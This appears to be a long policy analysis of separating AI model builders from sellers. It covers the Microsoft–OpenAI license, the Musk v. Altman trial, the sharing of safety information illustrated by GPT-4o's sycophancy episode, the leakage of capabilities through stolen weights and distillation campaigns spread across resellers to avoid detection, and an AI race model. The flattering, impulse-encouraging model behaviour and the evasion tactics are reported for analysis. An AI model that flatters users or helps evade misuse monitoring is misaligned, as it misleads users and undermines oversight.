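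Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it had leverage because it could offer the staff jobs. It also had the chips they needed and a license to the technology they had been working on. Unlike DeepMind's researchers, OpenAI's staff could probably have continued their work elsewhere with little interruption. In that sense the license undermined the board that had approved it, because if the staff had left, the directors would have kept formal authority over a company with few people to run it.

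The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem, because the board did not explain its decision well at the time and never claimed that a particular model was too dangerous to release. Employees also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including the value of their shares in a company then worth about $80 billion. If the board had dismissed him over a specific, documented danger, more of the staff might have supported it, but it would still have faced the same offer from Microsoft.

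### Approval rights and the 2025 restructuring

At the trial, Musk's lawyers tried to show that Microsoft had controlled OpenAI all along. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, acknowledged under cross-examination that the company had at one point contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. He also said Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval.

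That record is equally consistent with a hands-off investor and with one whose wishes OpenAI knew and took into account before asking, as the bargaining model would predict for a laboratory with one dominant funder. Microsoft's rights covered transactions such as mergers and restructurings, not model releases, so it could not use them to force a launch. But they gave it a strong position whenever OpenAI wanted to change its structure, which OpenAI badly wanted to do in 2025.

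The restructuring turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which investors generally prefer to capped profits. Microsoft supported the change and ended up with a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The same agreement gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI and committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also benefited, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Nobody outside the talks can say exactly which concessions were traded for which, but OpenAI gave up much of the AGI clause when it needed Microsoft's support.

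The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its formal powers over the company's board and releases, but it would get a smaller share of the gains if the company was very successful. Under the old structure, all profits above the investors' caps would have gone to the nonprofit, and OpenAI had said that AGI would be worth many times those caps. The nonprofit now held only 26% of the shares. Schizer, Musk's expert witness on nonprofits, testified that in both the 2023 and 2025 deals the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return.

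The Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from launching a model, but it may not be able to stop Microsoft, which has its own license to OpenAI's models. The October announcement promised "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI without specifying who decides what is appropriate. The full contract may give the committee a say over Microsoft's products as well. If it doesn't, Microsoft could release a model that the committee had kept out of ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that Microsoft has tried this, and doing so would risk a public fight with a company in which it owns shares worth more than $100 billion.

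### A verdict about the calendar

*Musk v. Altman* might have settled whether OpenAI's nonprofit had given away more than a charity is allowed to. Three claims went to trial: that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft might have known of wrongdoing, enough to let a jury decide (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). The evidence included a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott testified that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk, and that he later learned Hoffman was investing in the for-profit arm.

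The jury never reached these questions. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, since the law gave him three years and he had filed in 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the claim against OpenAI (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

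OpenAI and Microsoft therefore won without a ruling on whether they had acted properly. Timing matters for anyone designing a similar license, because the important changes to OpenAI's structure and contracts came in small steps over six years, most of them partly confidential, and a donor who waited to see where they led lost the right to object. A public official with a continuing duty to supervise charities, such as a state attorney general, is probably better placed than a private donor to enforce a nonprofit's mission.

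### What the license paid for

OpenAI argues that without Microsoft's money it would have become irrelevant. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. The early results support him. Within six months of the 2019 deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the model that made its reputation. Microsoft eventually committed to invest $13 billion. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026, far more than any donor had offered. Microsoft's direct revenue from the partnership was about $9.5 billion through March 2025, so for years it put much more money into research through the license and its investment than it earned back.

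This is a good defense of the decision to take the money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept control of its models. OpenAI's critics would say that it gave up that control in exchange. A better argument for the license compares OpenAI with a department of an integrated company. When Microsoft skipped the joint board, people at OpenAI had already objected, and an OpenAI director eventually heard about it. If OpenAI had been part of Microsoft, the objection might have gone no further than a manager. The separation produced a second opinion, which has some value, but OpenAI couldn't make Microsoft follow it.

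OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft. Amazon said in February 2026 that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and since April OpenAI has been free to offer its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft has become more dependent on OpenAI, although it is also working with Anthropic and building its own models. Foley notes that OpenAI's commitments made up about $280 billion, or 45%, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. OpenAI could probably negotiate a better license today, but Microsoft's existing rights run through 2032 and cover models that OpenAI has not built yet.

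## What safety information is lost between the builder and the seller?

When one organization builds a model and another sells it, the builder knows how the model was trained and tested, while the seller knows how people use it. Engineers usually need both kinds of information to fix a fault, but each organization has reasons to withhold the most useful part of what it knows. Even a single company can fail to combine the two, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

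### What each side would need to send

| Information | Who has it | What the other side needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training history: the data used and the behavior rewarded | Builder | Guessing where the model will misbehave in a particular product |
| Test results, including failures and gaps in the testing | Builder | Deciding which uses to allow |
| Known weaknesses, such as prompts that get around safeguards | Builder | Writing filters and watching for attacks |
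| Notice of each update | Builder | Rechecking a product that worked with the old version |
| Misuse, such as an account that writes malware | Seller | Training the next model to refuse, and warning other sellers |
| Accidents and complaints, with the conversations that led to them | Seller | Reproducing the fault and finding its cause |
| Uses that nobody planned for | Seller | Designing tests for them |
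| The product's setup: hidden instructions, filters, tools, extra training | Seller | Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the product |

Training history can matter to a seller. For example, a firm selling a tutoring app would want to know whether training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, because such a model might tell pupils that their wrong answers are right.

The builder can't interpret a complaint without knowing the product's setup. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's answers vary greatly with its instructions and context. Many of the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when another company connects its software to the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the developer's servers. The other company is then responsible for adding safeguards. Strauss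 and colleagues found little or no published research on how many companies do so, or how well it works. They add that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered only people using Anthropic's app, not business customers on the API. Developers are therefore already partly separated from the firms that build on their models, and the public knows very little about what happens in those firms' products.

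### Why each side would hold back

A contract can require both sides to report safety incidents, but it has to define what counts as one. Suppose the seller must report any "serious safety incident" within three days. If a chatbot praises a user for stopping a medicine and the user falls ill a month later, the conversation will look like that of a satisfied customer, and the seller may never connect it to the illness. The seller may also have promised business customers to keep their prompts confidential or delete them, so it can't share the records the builder needs.

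Privacy law is another obstacle. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets a company reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. It gives extra protection to data about health, a subject people often discuss with chatbots. An integrated company faces the same rules, but it doesn't have to send the data to a second company that the customer may never have heard of. A seller could remove names or send only statistics. The builder can learn from statistics that something is wrong, but an engineer trying to reproduce a fault usually needs the conversation itself.

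Rivalry can discourage both the builder and the seller from sharing information. If a builder licensed its model to five firms and told them how it was trained, it would be informing five possible competitors. Its list of known weaknesses would also help anyone who wanted to attack the model. The seller's records show what customers want and will pay for, which is valuable to a builder considering selling its own products. OpenAI and Microsoft were in roughly this position once both sold to the same customers.

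Both sides also worry about lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues call AI companies' secrecy an economically rational response to litigation risk and competition, since detailed records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They are writing about companies that withhold data from outside researchers, but a seller would have much the same reasons to withhold data from the builder. A written warning from the builder could also be used as evidence that the seller knew of a danger, so the seller's lawyers may prefer not to receive a very specific one.

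Strauss and colleagues propose a remedy for outside researchers that could also work between a builder and a seller. Companies would provide three feeds for high-risk uses: event logs with statistical noise added to protect individuals, traces of how the system operated, and a record of each model's version, training methods and known limits. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that shared data would get some protection from liability, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. A builder could get roughly the same access as an auditor. Liability protection is probably the hardest part to reproduce in a private contract, because an agreement between two companies not to sue each other wouldn't stop an injured customer from suing both.

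### A fault that testing missed

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a release exposing a fault. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to OpenAI's reinforcement learning. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

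Before launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions, the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI favored the test results over their vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

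Real use therefore exposed in two days a fault that weeks of preparation might have missed. It also showed that many customers were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. A research organization with no users could hardly have discovered this by testing the model internally.

But OpenAI already had much of the knowledge it needed. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The release process did not yet use any of that work and had no test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while those for deception and invented facts were mainly used to track progress. The information was lost between departments of one company, even though no contract or privacy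 law stopped them from sharing it.

Data from users also helped cause the fault. A seller would gladly pass on clicks of approval, since they are easy to collect, reveal few secrets and measure something that helps sales. Under a split, the builder might receive millions of clicks and very few accounts of harm. If it trained on the clicks, it could make the same mistake as OpenAI, and the seller might be slow to object to a model that its customers liked. Once someone objected, the seller could go back to the old version if it still had a copy, but only the builder could trace the problem to the new reward.

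### How release finds rare faults

Sycophancy was a common fault that nobody had measured, so a suitable test could have found it before launch. Rare faults are a stronger reason to learn from release. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of encountering it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 500 times a week, and if one affected user in a hundred complained, OpenAI would receive about five complaints.

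Now suppose five sellers each had a fifth of those users. Each would receive one complaint a week and could easily dismiss it as a misunderstanding. Only a builder that collected all five complaints would see a pattern. Licensing to several sellers gives the builder more bargaining power, but it also spreads the evidence among them, so the builder has to be stricter about reporting.

In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he could not think of another engineering discipline that had made its products safer mostly by thinking about safety in advance. He argued that aircraft crash less than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them.

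Aviation also separates builders from operators, but manufacturers still learn about faults because regulators require airlines to report certain defects and public investigators examine crashes. So a split doesn't have to keep safety information from the builder if the law requires reporting and investigation. Strauss and colleagues list aviation among several industries whose mandatory disclosure and independent testing have no equivalent in AI.

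### The case against testing on users

One objection to learning about safety from deployment is that users can be harmed in the process. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so people who relied on ChatGPT for advice had no reason to be more careful that weekend. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it couldn't undo any impulsive decisions the new one had encouraged. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots, which have invented personalities, encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with them. The company may learn from such harm, but the teenagers hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

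Learning from release also requires failures small enough to recover from, as Sydney's were. If a model's first serious failure helped someone release a dangerous virus, rolling the model back the next day would achieve very little. Evidence about such dangers has to come from tests before the model's release, even if they are imperfect.

Neither point rules out gradual release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it might add an "alpha" phase in which users volunteer to try a model and comment on it. Volunteers know they are testing a model, and there are fewer of them than in a full release. They would probably find common faults like sycophancy, but few of the faults that appear once in a million conversations. They may also differ from the people most at risk, since someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to sign up as a tester.

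### Safe Superintelligence and its founder's change of mind

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) took the case against early release further than any other well-funded laboratory. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to do research without selling anything along the way. SSI promised "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and said that its business model would insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressures. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that the company meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet companies' term for content moderation. This explains why he thought he could do without users, since reactor designers try to prevent accidents before they switch the reactor on, while content moderators need to see what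 people post.

In November 2025, when Patel asked whether SSI still planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding the market, where competition forces a company into difficult trade-offs. But he now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might affect the company's plans. His main reason was that people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine very powerful AI from reading about it and need to see it work. He also said that even a straight shot would involve gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

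Patel wanted release to reveal faults in the system, while Sutskever mostly wanted it to prepare the world for what was coming. Licensing models to a seller would serve Patel's purpose only if the seller reported faults back to the research organization, but it would serve Sutskever's without any reports, as long as the public could see what the models did.

In the same interview, Sutskever compared a future AI to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Such a system would make the division of knowledge between builder and seller harder to manage. It would keep changing after release, so the builder's tests would apply to a version that no longer existed. If it learned on the seller's machines, the seller would hold part of its training history, and the builder would need that history to understand its own model.

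SSI's public position has hardly changed in 2026. When NVIDIA (2026) announced a partnership with SSI in July, it used the language of SSI's founding, describing a straight-shot laboratory with one goal and one product. The deal would increase SSI's compute about tenfold, and Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA invested after getting what it called "rare access" to this research, so a chip supplier has seen work that the public has not. The announcement gave no amount, but FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion, out of about $8 billion that SSI has raised. An investor said in August that SSI was about to launch a model, but no launch followed. According to FutureSearch, SSI has released no model, product or paper in more than two years.

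Because of that silence, outsiders cannot judge whether SSI's isolation has made its work safer. SSI has no customers, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that some of its investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. If so, SSI has given up the knowledge that users provide by avoiding the market, but still faces some pressure to release a product.

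### What companies publish about models in use

If companies learned about safety from selling models, their research should show it. Strauss and colleagues reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading US universities. They classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses, such as "clinician" or "misinformation". To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors.

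After that adjustment, 67 corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses, or 4% of the companies' output. The universities published 217, or 6% of theirs.

| Area | Corporate papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 6 | 16 |
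| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall but more than six times as many on misinformation. None of the papers on behavior covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although these are among the most common safeguards in products. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them, mostly before release.

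Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger and prioritizes unlikely catastrophes. The companies have the best data on live systems but the least reason to publish bad news about them. This explanation is plausible, and the sycophancy episode came one month after the study's period ended. But the study measures what companies publish, which may be much less than they know. It leaves out system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and it can't count internal monitoring. Its search for a few dozen words will also miss papers that use other terms.

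The universities' 6% suggests that separation may not solve this problem. Universities have no chatbot to protect, yet they gave such uses only slightly more attention, probably in part because they can't get the data. A research organization without customers would have one less reason to hide what happens in use, but it would also lose the easiest way to find out, and would have the same difficulty as universities unless its licensees sent it records.

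### Moving safety staff closer and farther away

Google and OpenAI have both reorganized their safety staff in recent years, which gives some idea of how they weigh closeness to the models against other aims. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told Google's staff in April 2024 that responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group. Pichai said the changes would clarify accountability and strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users. In effect, Google put some of its specialists near the builders and others near the users, and relied on the two groups to talk to each other.

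In 2026 Google moved its 90-member responsibility team from DeepMind to its lobbying department, in a reorganization that DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates to early September. The team tests whether Google's models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

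Google has a point, since a team that works across many products can notice problems that several of them share. But the staff's complaint is more serious than the usual one about distance, because they feared losing independence as well as access. An independent safety laboratory gives up some access to the builders in return for independence. These employees would be farther from the models and would also answer to a department that has to defend Google's record to governments.

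In July 2026, OpenAI instead merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, according to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

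Such a merger could help with the kind of failure that OpenAI described in 2025. Safety staff who work alongside researchers are more likely to hear about a new reward signal in time to design a test for it. But one executive now answers for both research progress and the checks on it, and progress is easier to measure. A month after the merger, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its hacking abilities, so the new structure evidently allowed some caution. It is not known whether OpenAI would have acted sooner under the old structure.

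Neither company appears to have published data on whether its safety work improved or got worse after these moves. Useful data would include how many serious faults each company found before launch and how many its customers found after launch, for the year before and the year after each move. Both companies could probably compile those figures from their own records.

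## Does a split spread dangerous capabilities to more organizations?

When a company splits into one that builds models and one that sells them, the builder has to pass something to the seller, and whatever it passes can spread to other organizations. Dangerous capabilities leak from a developer in four main ways: employees leave with what they know, someone takes the model's files, the developer licenses its research methods, or outsiders train imitations on the model's answers. Integrated companies already leak in all four ways. A split makes leaks much worse mainly when it creates another organization that can build frontier models, which depends on the license terms and on who gets the compute.

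### Know-how that leaves with people or in a contract

A research spin-off starts with people who remember which experiments worked and, often more usefully, which failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on how developers with little compute compete, describes know-how spreading through gossip, job changes and attempts to reconstruct a rival's work from public information. Sometimes rivals only need to learn that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

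Epoch AI doubts that such borrowing can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. A laboratory that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. Borrowed methods don't replace experiments either, since the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A few researchers who resign and rent chips therefore add little danger at first. But a spin-off backed by its former owner's money and data centers has both the know-how and the compute.

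A license that includes research methods has much the same effect, even if no staff move. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods went to one of the few companies rich enough to use them at full scale. A research organization that wanted to avoid creating a competitor would license only finished models, although a product company that provides most of the funding may well insist on the methods too.

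### Handing over the files, or only the answers

A licensee can receive the model's weights and run them itself, or it can forward its customers' requests to the builder's servers.

| | Licensee holds the files | Licensee uses the builder's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations a thief could take the files from | The builder and every licensee | The builder and its cloud supplier, if it has one |
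| Who could remove the safeguards built into the model | The builder, a licensee or a thief | The builder |
| Who can spot misuse | Each licensee, for its own customers | The builder, across all licensees |
| What happens after a serious fault | The builder asks each licensee to stop | The builder switches the model off |
| Can customers train imitations on the answers? | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each organization that holds the files has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. If the builder gives copies to five licensees, the chance that at least one organization loses them rises from 2% to about 11%. The real chances would differ between organizations, and the builder could easily be the least secure. A large cloud company probably guards its data centers better than a small nonprofit could, so a licensed copy at Microsoft may add less risk than this example assumes.

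The theft of a model's files also can't be undone. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once an open-weight model's files are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that people who have the files can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A licensed copy is safer than a public one as long as the licensee keeps it secure. In 2023 Meta gave the files of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them online.

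Giving access only through servers is less risky, but it still exposes the model to the staff of every partner. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 companies access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat were using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. David Lindner, a security executive, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies had access, and said that each company Anthropic added made such a leak more likely. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. It could use the model but didn't have the files, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, though Anthropic hadn't yet done so when Bloomberg published its report.

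### Imitations trained on a model's answers

The best-documented leak of AI capabilities in 2026 came through ordinary sales channels. It involved distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they forbid customers to build competing models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also warned that models distilled from Claude this way were unlikely to keep its safeguards.

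Anthropic later accused Alibaba as well, attributing to it 28.8 million exchanges made through almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington policy group, puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more. These figures are Anthropic's own allegations. The Alibaba accounts averaged roughly 26 exchanges a day each, which a busy programmer might easily send, so the campaign would stand out only to someone who could compare thousands of accounts.

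Adding sellers could make distillation harder to detect. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese developers spread their requests over the American developers' own services, cloud companies and resellers so that none of them would see the whole pattern. A laboratory that licensed its model to five product firms would give such developers five more services to spread requests over. The laboratory would see every request if it ran the model on its own servers, though the sellers might not tell it who the customers were. It would see none of the requests if it had given the firms the model files. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, and a license could require sellers to do so.

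Sources disagree about how much the imitators gain. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, disagrees. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot got between 150 and 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion in a similar stage of training. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter and that distillation isn't a crucial factor for any of them. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, he adds that distillation is becoming less important because more of a model's final performance now comes from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also concludes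 that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories.

The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have seen evidence that he hasn't, but their dates are not entirely reliable. They say DeepSeek was copying from GPT-5 by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

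Epoch AI takes a position in between. It finds the evidence patchy, but tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold. The savings are larger for narrow skills. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on a test of advanced science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. The larger savings for narrow skills are worrying for safety, because somebody who wants to break into computers doesn't need a model that is good at everything.

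### Spin-offs that became competitors

OpenAI is the earliest case, although it was never part of DeepMind. Musk helped found it soon after DeepMind's 2015 safety meeting. The founders said their motive was safety, but they added another frontier developer. OpenAI's ChatGPT later pushed Google to speed up, though Google might have been racing by then anyway, against Meta or another company.

In 2021 Dario Amodei and other senior researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, saying they wanted a company centered on safety. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has since refused the Pentagon some uses of its models, which suggests that the motive had some effect. But Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. By August 2026, Axios was describing Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety-minded founders had set up both companies partly because they distrusted an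 existing laboratory.

Sutskever also left OpenAI to found a laboratory, and Murati now runs a competitor. None of this required splitting the company. Google has also lost several top researchers to rival laboratories, including a co-leader of its Gemini models. A formal spin-off therefore adds to departures that are already common, and the main difference is probably that a whole team leaves together with funding.

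Discovery Loop is an example of a friendlier split. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google to start it in August 2026 with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) reports that Dean and Ghemawat left on good terms. The founders' past work includes Gemini and Google's AI chips, and Dean and Vinyals co-wrote the 2015 paper on knowledge distillation, the technique that today's imitation methods are named after.

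Discovery Loop's founders say they aim to make science faster. Neither the company's launch page nor Dean's December post, *Our Seed Round* (2026), mentions AI safety. The company plans to automate machine-learning research first and apply the results to its own technology before moving on to other fields. Dean writes that it has raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, has a team of 43, and has run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents work on its models and infrastructure. It has also started sharing early results with a few companies.

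Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is very little next to Anthropic's compute commitments, so it is too early to count the company as another frontier developer. But it is one more organization handing AI research to AI agents, and its staff know how Google builds its models. The case shows how quickly a friendly spin-off can get started, but it provides little evidence about whether safety motives survive competition, because the founders didn't leave to make AI safer.

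### How an extra team changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine how additional developers affect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

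The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who builds a successful AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same level of safety, s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also raises the chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

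With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk rises even though extra rivals don't increase the reward for cutting corners, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, or everyone's, the risk in this example rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. If enmity (e) is lowered to 0.5 and the teams again know no one's capability, including their own, the risk falls to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

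Splitting a laboratory into one organization that builds models and another that sells them does not change the number of teams building frontier models. That number rises if the seller starts building its own, or if a spin-off starts building them while its former owner continues. In the example with no information and full enmity, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, while adding a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. By this reasoning, OpenAI's entry in 2015, when there were few serious competitors, would have added much more risk than another laboratory's entry would today.

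Spin-offs may also differ in enmity. People who leave because they think their old laboratory is reckless may see its success as close to a disaster, which would put e near 1. Google, by contrast, has a stake in Discovery Loop and would share in its success. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

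Adding teams to the race increases the danger except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams can lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be weak.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, while real developers release new AI systems every few months and can learn from small failures. It also draws every team's capability from the same range, so a startup of 43 people has the same chances as Google. Its most useful result for evaluating a split is that a new developer can make the others less careful even if it never has an accident.

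### Would a laboratory with nothing to sell leak less?

Supporters of separation can reply that a research organization without a product might publish less, serve fewer customers and have less reason to race. The race model partly supports them. A laboratory with no launches reveals less about its progress, and one with no market share to lose may mind less if somebody else builds a safe AI first, which means lower enmity. A laboratory without a product would also be harder to copy. Epoch AI points out that imitators would struggle to keep up if developers kept their most powerful models to themselves or chose their customers. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, so nobody can distill its models.

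But research organizations don't always keep their findings secret. Scientists often want to publish, and a laboratory that can't offer them valuable shares may have to let them. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which developers would need in order to agree to slow down together.

One laboratory's restraint also achieves little if another sells something similar. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, but the Chinese developer Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, according to the three US agencies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricting future models would set imitators back only temporarily,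 and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

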